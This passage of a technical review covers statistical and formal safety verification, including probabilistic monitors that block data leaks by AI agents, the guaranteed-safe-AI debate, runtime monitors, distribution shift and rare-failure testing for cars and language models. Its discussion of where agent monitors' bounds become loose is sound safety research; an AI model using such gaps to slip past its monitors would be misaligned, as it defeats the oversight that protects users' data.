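But the redaction tool might fail only on files that contain personal data, in which case the first kind of leak has probability 0.1 instead of 0.09. If that leak also never coincides with personal data in B, the total probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the monitor blocks any message at 0.3 or above, it would allow this one under independence but block it in the worst case.

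The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a failure probability of 0.1 twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.01 that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1.

Finding the exact worst case requires considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the resulting bound is never below the true worst case, though it may be higher.

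They tested this on 197 sequences of terminal commands and 377 recorded agent runs, leaving out any that were too complex for the exact calculation. On the terminal commands, with a risk limit of 0.5, their method blocked exactly the actions whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. A simulation that assumed the facts were independent missed about 30% of those actions, as did a monitor that first turned each probability into a yes or no. Their method took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with about one second for an earlier tool that also allows for connected facts.

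These results show that the bound is close to the exact worst case on small problems. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detector and redaction probabilities at random, so the results do not measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. The perfect detection rate follows from their proof, since a monitor whose bound is never too low will catch every action whose worst-case risk exceeds the limit.

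Engineers would have to measure how often the tools fail, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using a Clopper-Pearson limit to bound the failure rates. For example, a redaction tool that fails on 5 of 100 test documents would get an upper limit of about 0.10 with 95% confidence. The test documents have to resemble those the agent will handle, and if several tools are measured, $\delta$ has to be split among them. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot affect how often the tools fail. A later section discusses attackers who can.

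An upper bound on probability that assumes nothing about how facts are connected becomes loose in long runs. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of containing personal data, the worst-case probability that the result contains some is 1. The probability is 0.64 if the files are independent and 0.02 if they are all copies of one document. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 1 in such cases. If engineers know that some files tend to be sensitive together, they can add this to the calculation and get a tighter upper bound.

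Another limitation is that someone has to write rules for each tool, such as that copying a file also copies its personal data, or that joining two files combines the personal data in both. This is easy for standard commands, but many agents write and run their own programs, and nobody can write rules for those in advance.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

All of these methods check an agent against a model of its surroundings, whether that is a game, a few facts about a kitchen or a set of rules for files. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes doing this for powerful AI systems in general. It has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the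 world model. These parts correspond closely to the three inputs that Seshia and Sadigh listed in 2016, and Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

A proof is attractive mainly because it covers every situation in the world model, including those that nobody thought to test. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let an AI system they do not trust write the proof and use a simple program to check it.

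Critics object mainly to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and carry over to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the threats that matter most, such as an engineered virus, he thinks nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model or measure the starting conditions well enough.

This objection also has a statistical side. The probability of harm is roughly at most the probability that the proof allows plus the probability that the world departs from the model. Suppose the proof limits harm to one case in a million, and the world model has made 1,000 predictions without an error. With 95% confidence, those predictions show only that the model is wrong in at most 0.3% of similar cases. The total bound is therefore about 0.3%, and a stronger proof would barely lower it. A powerful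 AI system may also create situations unlike any in which people tested the model.

One reply is that a world model only needs to include everything that could happen, as a sound abstraction does, rather than predict exactly what will happen. Such a model is easier to defend, but if it includes a very wide range of outcomes, it rules out useful actions along with dangerous ones. Another reply is to limit the AI to an area that engineers already model well, such as an electricity grid. This is more convincing, but it provides no guarantees for general-purpose agents.

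Bengio, Cohen and colleagues address uncertainty about the world model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They consider many possible world models, weight them by how well they fit the data, and judge an action by a cautious model that is still plausible. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.95 and assigns an action a risk of 0.001, while another has a weight of 0.05 and assigns it a risk of 0.4. The average risk is about 0.02, but a cautious system would use 0.4 and refuse. The guarantee requires the true model to be among those considered, which critics doubt. The work is theoretical, and the paper leaves practical versions as an open problem.

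Results since then support the proposal only in small, closed settings. A checker can certify a planner with 53 tokens or track personal data through a dozen facts. Dantas and colleagues report that verified agent systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks can take hundreds.

Writing the formal models is also a problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer models may do better. Grammar is easy to check automatically, but checking meaning in this test required correct translations for comparison. A new task has no such translations, and a verifier that works from a mistranslated problem can approve an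 unsafe plan.

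## Using a guarantee in a new environment

Suppose engineers verify a taxiing aircraft with images from one airport and then want to use it at another, where the light and the colour of the concrete are different. The network's error rates will change, and the old guarantee may no longer hold. If the engineers know how large the change can be, they can correct the guarantee for it.

### Small changes over many steps

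The usual measure of change is the total variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$. It is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event $A$:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

For example, TaxiNet estimates a right heading as left with probability 0.107. If this rises to 0.108 at the new airport and the probability of a correct estimate falls by the same amount, the distance is 0.001.

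Now suppose that the distance is at most $\eta$ in every state. Imagine two aircraft, one at each airport, that receive the same estimate whenever the two distributions allow it. They receive different estimates with probability at most $\eta$ per step, and until that happens they move identically. Over $T$ steps, the shift can therefore add up in the same way as sampling error:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + T\eta.$$

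With $\eta = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the shift can raise the failure probability by as much as 0.1. If the verified limit was 0.01, the failure probability in the new environment is only guaranteed to be at most 0.11.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every differing estimate causes a failure. In the three-state taxiing model, raising the probabilities of drifting and of leaving the taxiway from 0.1 to 0.101 adds about 0.0015 to the ten-step failure probability, while the bound allows for an increase of 0.01. The bound is useless for large changes. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. If both sets of images have a similar mix of headings, $\eta$ is at least 0.37, and the bound exceeds 1 after three steps.

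Measuring $\eta$ is also hard. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating a single error rate to within 0.001 takes about 1.84 million images from the new airport. Engineers with that many images could measure the new error rates and verify the system again.

### Checking whether the old intervals still fit

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues instead estimate how likely it is that the new error rates lie within the intervals of the old model. Their method has three steps:

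1. **Abstraction.** Divide the state space into tiles, collect the network's estimates in each tile in the original environment, and build an interval MDP from the counts.
2. **Verification.** Compute the worst-case probability of meeting the requirement.
3. **Validation.** Collect estimates in the new environment and compute the probability that its true error rates lie inside the intervals.

The validation step is Bayesian and uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each tile starts with a parameter of 1 for every possible estimate, and the engineers add the number of times that estimate occurs in the new data. For example, suppose there are eleven possible estimates, and the first five occur 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 times while the other six don't occur. The first five parameters become 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8, and the other six stay at 1. The engineers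 then draw many sets of probabilities from the resulting distribution. The tile's validity is the share of these sets in which every probability lies inside its interval.

With only two outcomes, right and wrong, we can calculate the validity directly. Suppose the network erred on 20 of 200 images in the original environment, which gives a 95% interval of 0.062 to 0.150:

| New images | Errors among them | Validity |
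|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 2 | about 0 |

Low validity does not mean the system is unsafe. With 20 new images, validity is low because there is little data, although the observed error rate has not changed. With 2 errors in 200 images, validity is close to zero because the network now performs better than the interval allows.

The method produces three numbers. The data confidence, $1-\delta$, and the safety probability, $1-\epsilon$, make up the nested guarantee for the original environment. The safety probability holds for any system inside the intervals. The third number, the validity, is a degree of belief, given the new data, that the new environment lies inside the intervals.

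The claim about the new environment combines the safety probability with the validity. If the new error rates lie inside the intervals, the safety bound holds in the new environment, whether or not the intervals contained the old rates. The data confidence affects the claim only through the width of the intervals. In the example above, raising it from 95% to 99.9% moves the upper end of the interval from 0.150 to about 0.19. The new error rate is then more likely to lie inside the interval, but the model checker must allow for a network that errs about 19% of the time, so the safety probability it can prove is lower. Peper and colleagues observed this trade-off in both of their case studies.

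### The goal-reaching test

In the main case study, a simulated agent crosses a square of 12 by 12 units, from the corner at (0, 0) towards a waypoint at (10, 10). It knows its own position but gets noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. To succeed, it has to come within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the walls beyond the waypoint. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With $\delta = 0.05$, the verified probability of success was at least 0.69 from the origin and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

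These bounds are cautious, since all the test runs in the unchanged environment succeeded, which puts the true probability above 0.99. The bounds also depend heavily on the grid. In a separate comparison of tile sizes, the bound was 0.067 for tiles 0.8 units wide, 0.695 for 0.75 and 0.9998 for 0.5. The main experiment's bounds are lower than 0.9998, even though it used the same 0.5-unit tiles and the same $\delta$. The paper does not explain why, but the starting points may have differed.

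Peper and colleagues created new environments by adding a constant offset to the waypoint estimates. They collected 1,000 runs in each environment. Validity was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the unchanged environment and 0 for ten shifted environments, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups.

This test was easy, however, because the agent succeeded in at most 50.5% of runs in the shifted environments, and in only 2.5% in the worst one. A few dozen runs would have exposed the problem without any model. The offsets in these environments were between 2.45 and 3 units. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller offsets, where engineers would most need help, because the success rates did not clearly contradict the verified range, which left no firm label to test against.

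When complete runs are available, counting successes again gives a stronger result than the verified 0.69. But the validation step uses only separate estimates with known positions, so it could save effort where images are easy to collect and complete runs are dangerous.

A second case study used Mountain Car with noisy images. The verified probability of reaching the goal was 0.9991, but this was for starting points where the car was already moving fast and only about four steps from the goal.

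### One figure for many tiles

The reported validities are medians over all the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little new data get a low validity even when nothing has changed, so the lowest value is a poor indicator of a shift. The median is a reasonable alarm signal, but the theorem about new environments requires the error rates to lie inside the intervals in every tile. The median can be 0.7 even if almost half the tiles, including all those next to the walls, have a validity of 0.

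The paper presents the theorem as a guarantee for its most conservative method, which uses the lowest validity of any tile. Even this method is too optimistic. Each tile has its own independent Dirichlet distribution, so the probability that all the tiles fit is the product of their validities. If each of the 576 tiles had a validity of 0.75, the product would be about 10<sup>−72</sup>. For the product to be 0.94, each tile would need a validity of 0.9999. The reported 0.65 to 0.78 is therefore not the probability that the 0.69 bound holds.

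The abstraction step has a similar gap. The published algorithm divides $\delta$ among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to 29 of the 576 tiles could be expected to have a wrong interval. Dividing $\delta$ among the tiles as well would fix this but would widen the intervals. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating the validation on the states that matter most to the verified result. This would help because fewer tiles would have to fit.

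### Conformal bounds that allow for a shift

Conformal prediction can allow for a shift without data from the new environment if the engineers state in advance how large the shift may be. Suppose an error bound covers 97% of runs in the old environment, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of runs is at most 0.02. By the definition of that distance, the same bound covers at least 95% of runs in the new environment. So if the engineers accept a miss rate of $\epsilon$ and expect a shift of up to $\eta$, they should calibrate for a miss rate of about $\epsilon-\eta$.

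Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, give a formula with a small correction for the number of calibration runs $n$:

$$\bar\epsilon = 1-\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big)(1-\epsilon+\eta).$$

The bound is then the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\bar\epsilon)\rceil$. With 1,000 runs and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is the 951st smallest score in ordinary conformal prediction, the 972nd for a shift of 0.02, and the 992nd for a shift of 0.04. With a shift of 0.05 there is no valid bound, because the shift could consist entirely of runs with huge errors.

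Hashemi and colleagues use this correction to carry a guarantee from a simulator to a real system. They train a small network to predict a whole run from its starting state, compute the network's reachable set, and enlarge that set by the conformal bound. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the same correction to predictions of whether a running system will violate a temporal-logic requirement. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends this to requirements about space as well as time.

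In these methods, the shift is a distance between distributions of whole runs. A change of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.1 over 100 steps, which already rules out a 95% guarantee. However, only the distribution of the scores has to stay close. If the new airport has different paint but the network makes the same errors, the scores stay the same even though the images change.

The user has to supply $\eta$. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, points out that robust control makes similar assumptions about how far a system may differ from its model. An engineer can often measure such a limit for a motor, but measuring one for camera images is much harder. The user can only guess $\eta$ without real runs, and hardly needs it once they are available, because 59 runs that all stay within the bound show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs exceed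 it. The correction is therefore most useful for finding out how much shift is possible before a guarantee fails.

### From simulation to robots

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train and verify controllers in simulation and then try them on hardware. Their August 2026 study covers a cart that balances a pole and a drone with four rotors. The procedure is:

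1. Use a linear approximation of the dynamics to calculate a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe.
2. Train a neural controller on simulated scenarios from this region.
3. Test it on fresh scenarios by statistical model checking. If a run violates a safety limit or performs much worse than expected, add that scenario to the training set and train again.
4. If no run fails, enlarge the region and repeat.

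With both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ set to 0.01, 459 runs without a failure are enough. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the provable region for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone. If these are ratios of volume, both correspond to an increase of about 57% in each direction, because the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve. Even in the small region, controllers from four standard learning methods violated the safety limits in at least 2.5% of scenarios for the cart and 5% for the drone.

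The stated confidence, like VERACITY's, does not account for repeated testing. If the procedure tested 50 bad controllers, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing could be about 40%. Curcio and colleagues restart the verification from scratch after each change, which makes each test valid on its own but does not correct for the number of tests.

The final controllers worked on both physical systems. They also worked when a powerful fan blew at the drone, while the provably safe linear controller failed. However, two controllers that had passed the statistical test in simulation with no violations behaved very differently on hardware. Without the fan, the one trained with added noise settled the cart in under 2 seconds, while the one trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds.

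Controllers from the first training stage had also passed the test, but in the smaller region. In the deployment trials, the first-stage cart controller trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. Neither first-stage drone controller finished a course in a second, more realistic simulator. The drone may have left its verified region while flying the course, so the cause of the drone failures is unclear.

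Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region is a practical sign that a controller is ready for hardware. Their results support this for two systems, but their guarantee covers only simulated scenarios. They leave a stronger link to real-world guarantees for future work. Closing the gap with hardware trials alone would take many trials, because ten successful flights show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%.

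### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

If nobody can predict how the environment will change, the system can check while it is running whether the assumptions of its proof still hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps for doing this: verifying the system under explicit assumptions, building a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combining these estimates into one.

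A proof for Mountain Car, for example, may assume that the car starts in a certain region and that its measurements fit a model with limited noise. A monitor compares recent measurements with each assumption and outputs its confidence that the assumption holds. This output needs calibration, so that the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the output is 0.8. If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest way to combine the two outputs is to multiply them.

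The table shows the average gap between the confidence and the observed frequency of safe runs, for Mountain Car and for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline:

| Monitor | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.079 |

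The product did better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression did as well or better, but it needs data in which both monitors run together. The product was still overconfident by about 0.18 in its worst range of outputs. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but increased the average gap to 0.239. Squaring had little effect on the overconfidence for Mountain Car.

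The product of the assumptions' probabilities is the exact probability that they all hold only if the assumptions are independent. For two assumptions with probabilities of 0.9, the product is 0.81, but the true probability that both hold can be anything from 0.8 to 0.9. For ten such assumptions, the product is 0.35 and the true probability can be anything from 0 to 0.9. A cautious designer can use the union bound instead.

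Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined monitor is no more overconfident about safety than it is about the assumptions, because the system has been verified to be safe whenever the assumptions hold. A low output is harder to interpret, since the system can remain safe after an assumption fails. The monitors cover only the listed assumptions and were calibrated on earlier data. If the new environment affects the monitor as well as the system, an output of 0.8 may no longer correspond to an 80% probability.

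In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, Ghosh and André check whether a completed run was safe, using a log with noisy and missing records. They simulate random runs, keep those that fit every record, and check whether these are safe. With their usual settings, 1,145 safe runs are enough to conclude that at least 99% of the possible histories are safe. All three case studies took less than 250 seconds. The conclusion depends on the simulator, which may no longer describe the system in a new environment. If hardly any simulated runs fit the log, the simulator may be wrong, but the method does not test for this.

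The monitor that Bensalem and colleagues propose checks each input to the network. During development, engineers record the network's internal features for many inputs, group similar ones and enclose each group in a box. Positive boxes contain examples of good decisions, and negative boxes contain examples of bad ones. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision if the input's features fall inside a positive box and rejects it if they fall inside a negative one.

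The engineers need one statistical bound on the error rate within each box and another on how often new inputs fall inside the boxes. For example, if there are 100 positive boxes and the network makes no mistakes on 300 fresh test inputs in each, the engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 2.5% in all of them at once. They need the second bound because a monitor can always achieve a low error rate by rejecting almost every input.

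Such a monitor can detect many unfamiliar inputs, because their features fall outside all the boxes. It misses changes that leave the features familiar. If snow covers the centreline and the network mistakes the edge line for it, the features may fall inside a positive box, and the monitor will then accept the wrong position. The 2.5% limit would not apply either, because it came from images without snow.

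## How much testing a rare failure demands

Even if the environment never changes, ordinary sampling cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability $p$ is, as before, the value at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one test fails, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if two fail, it becomes 6.3.

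The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. A system that only just met the requirement would have a 5% chance of passing the test.

The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, estimate that if a system meets it, there is still about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement for each would lead to accidents.

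### Debugging and backup versions

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Just waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They then asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

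Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because testing tends to first reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures, so the remaining bugs are harder to find and removing them helps less. In one command and control system, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and ruling this out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change than repairing a line of code, because it can alter the network's answer to any input.

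Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, testing each one separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole system. For example, if each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions would fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that this probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 1 in 100.

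Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. An experiment can expose dependence when failures are fairly common, but it cannot establish independence at the level an airliner needs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about a thousand times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably not include one.

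Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would meet their target if it failed on average once every 16 days of testing. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. But the example shows that the amount of testing depends on how many inputs a system receives, not how many hours it operates.

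### The mileage of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

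Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the smaller of these distances. It reports 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its published percentages imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

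These are the company's own figures, but they have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million earlier miles and found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the same study found 81% fewer injury crashes, though the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers.

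The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2016 human rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had no deaths over that distance, its 95% upper limit would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. But federal reports contain at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another car. One death raises the limit to 1.75.

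Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human figure also includes deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Waymo, because two human drivers often share one fatal crash, while a small fleet has the whole crash counted against it. Even so, the data do not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would reach 8.8 billion miles in about 43 years.

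The miles also cover many software releases, while the rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. The miles reflect a particular operational profile, too. Waymo's main cities have little snow, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California later suspended the company's driverless freeway driving because cars kept entering restricted areas. The low crash rate on city streets had not revealed this problem.

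### Reaching rare failures in a simulator

A simulator can make rare failures more frequent and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, engineers draw runs from a distribution $Q$ in which failures are common, instead of the true distribution $P$. They then weight each failure by its probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$, so a failure that $Q$ made a thousand times likelier counts only a thousandth as much:

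$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{P(\text{run } i)}{Q(\text{run } i)}.$$

Suppose that a taxiing aircraft has an accident only if three independent misreadings occur in a row, each with probability 0.001, so the probability of an accident is one in a billion. If engineers raise the probability of each misreading to 0.5 in simulation, one run in eight ends in an accident. To correct for the change, they give each accident a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^3$, or 8 in a billion. Multiplying this weight by the one-in-eight accident rate gives the true probability. With 1,000 runs, the typical error of the estimate is about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 billion runs to be as accurate.

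Importance sampling requires the engineers to know which events lead to failure. Splitting needs less knowledge, only a measure of how close a run is to failing. For an aircraft that must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, distance is an obvious choice:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start. Suppose 100 of them get 2 metres from the line. Save the complete state of each at that moment.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random numbers. Suppose 50 of these reach 4 metres. Save their states.
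3. Repeat from 4 metres. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs reach 6 metres.
4. Repeat from 6 metres. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs reach 8 metres.

The estimated probability of leaving the taxiway is the product of the four shares:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}.$$

Treating the stages as independent gives a typical error of about 40%. Ordinary simulation would need nearly six million runs to match that error, while splitting used 4,000 partial runs. The actual error is somewhat larger because many late runs descend from the same few early ones.

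Now suppose that one run in 10,000 starts on ice, and that half of the aircraft on ice slide off the taxiway. Ice alone then causes 50 accidents per million runs, so the estimate above is about fifty times too low. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs in the first stage start on ice, and the later stages cannot add it. If any do, the estimate will typically be around 500 per million. The method is right on average, but most single estimates will be far too low, and the calculated error will not reveal this. Importance sampling fails in the same way if its altered distribution gives too little weight to one route to failure.

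Repeating the whole analysis and trying other measures of closeness can help. But some failures have no intermediate stages. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events, not because stress gradually becomes too great. A network that misreads one unusual pattern of shadows may give no sign of trouble until it encounters that pattern. Neither method can find a failure that the simulation doesn't include.

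### Rare outputs of language models

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. If a developer tests a million responses and finds none dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous responses is 3 in a million. At a billion responses a day, that rate would still produce 3,000 dangerous ones.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate such small probabilities. They used models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a given token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on about four billion random inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear in ordinary sampling.

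One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the values that would produce the token, without ever producing it. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The models were tiny and the behaviour was a single token, so the experiment is far from measuring how often a large model gives dangerous advice.

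Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. A model's response to a prompt varies, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the behaviour. For a specific output, they can calculate this probability from the token probabilities even when it is far too small to observe. They then predict the largest such probability among many more prompts.

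The prediction uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If the largest probability is $10^{-a}$, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $a$ by roughly the same factor. Suppose the largest probability is $10^{-6}$ among 1,000 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 10,000, so $a$ falls by a third. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.002, for 100,000 prompts and about 0.017 for a million. A behaviour that no tester has seen could therefore become fairly likely for the worst prompt in a large deployment.

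Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict undesirable behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. The forecasts are useful warnings, but they are not upper bounds with a confidence level. They depend on users' prompts resembling the test prompts and on the trend continuing. A small group of unusual prompts can break the trend, just as ice makes splitting fail.

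### Adding the evidence of a proof

Tests are rarely the only evidence about a system. Engineers may also have a proof that a program meets its specification, although the proof could contain a mistake or the specification could be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that such evidence supports the claim that the program is perfect, meaning it never fails, rather than any particular low failure rate. Engineers can then attach a probability to the program being perfect.

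Conservative Bayesian inference combines this probability with test results. Let $\theta$ be the prior probability that the program is perfect. If it is not, its failure probability $p$ has some unknown distribution. After $n$ clean tests, the probability of failure on the next demand is, by Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,E\big[p(1-p)^n\big]}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,E\big[(1-p)^n\big]},$$

where $E$ is the average over the unknown distribution. The top of the fraction is the probability of $n$ successes followed by a failure, and the bottom is the probability of $n$ successes.

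The engineers don't need to know the distribution, because they can assume the worst. The bottom is at least $\theta$. In the top, $p(1-p)^n$ is small when $p$ is tiny, since the program then hardly ever fails, and also when $p$ is large, since the program would then have failed already. It is largest at $p = 1/(n+1)$, where it is just below $1/(en)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

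$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta\, e\, n}.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and 10,000 clean tests, this is about 4 in a million. An analyst who instead considered all values of $p$ equally likely beforehand would get about 100 in a million. The result depends heavily on $\theta$:

| Prior probability of perfection | Bound after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4 in a million |
| 0.9 | 4 in a million |
| 0.5 | 37 in a million |
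| 0.1 | 331 in a million |

Reaching one in a billion with $\theta = 0.9$ still takes about 41 million clean tests, far fewer than 3 billion. A perfect program also stays perfect, so the probability that the system never fails, however long it operates, is at least 0.9.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* also works with other kinds of partial belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes it as updating every prior distribution that fits the stated beliefs and reporting the worst result. The more fully the engineers specify their beliefs, the closer the result gets to an ordinary Bayesian answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses the method to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic transitions in a robot's Markov model when the only available data are runs without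 a catastrophe.

In the robot study, one possible belief is 90% confidence that a catastrophic failure has a probability below 0.001. Testing adds almost nothing to a belief like this on its own. The worst case includes a prior that puts all its weight at, or just below, 0.001, and no number of clean tests will change that prior. The possibility that $p$ is exactly zero allows clean tests to lower the bound.

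The weak point is the choice of $\theta$. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such data, the value 0.9 is an expert's judgement, and an expert who chooses 0.5 will get a bound that differs by a factor of about 100 from that of an expert who chooses 0.99.

### Perfection for the monitor

For a trained network, $\theta$ is practically zero, so the formula gives no useful bound. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that no one could believe a model used in the real world is perfect. TaxiNet, for example, got the heading wrong on 30% of its images, which already shows that it is not perfect.

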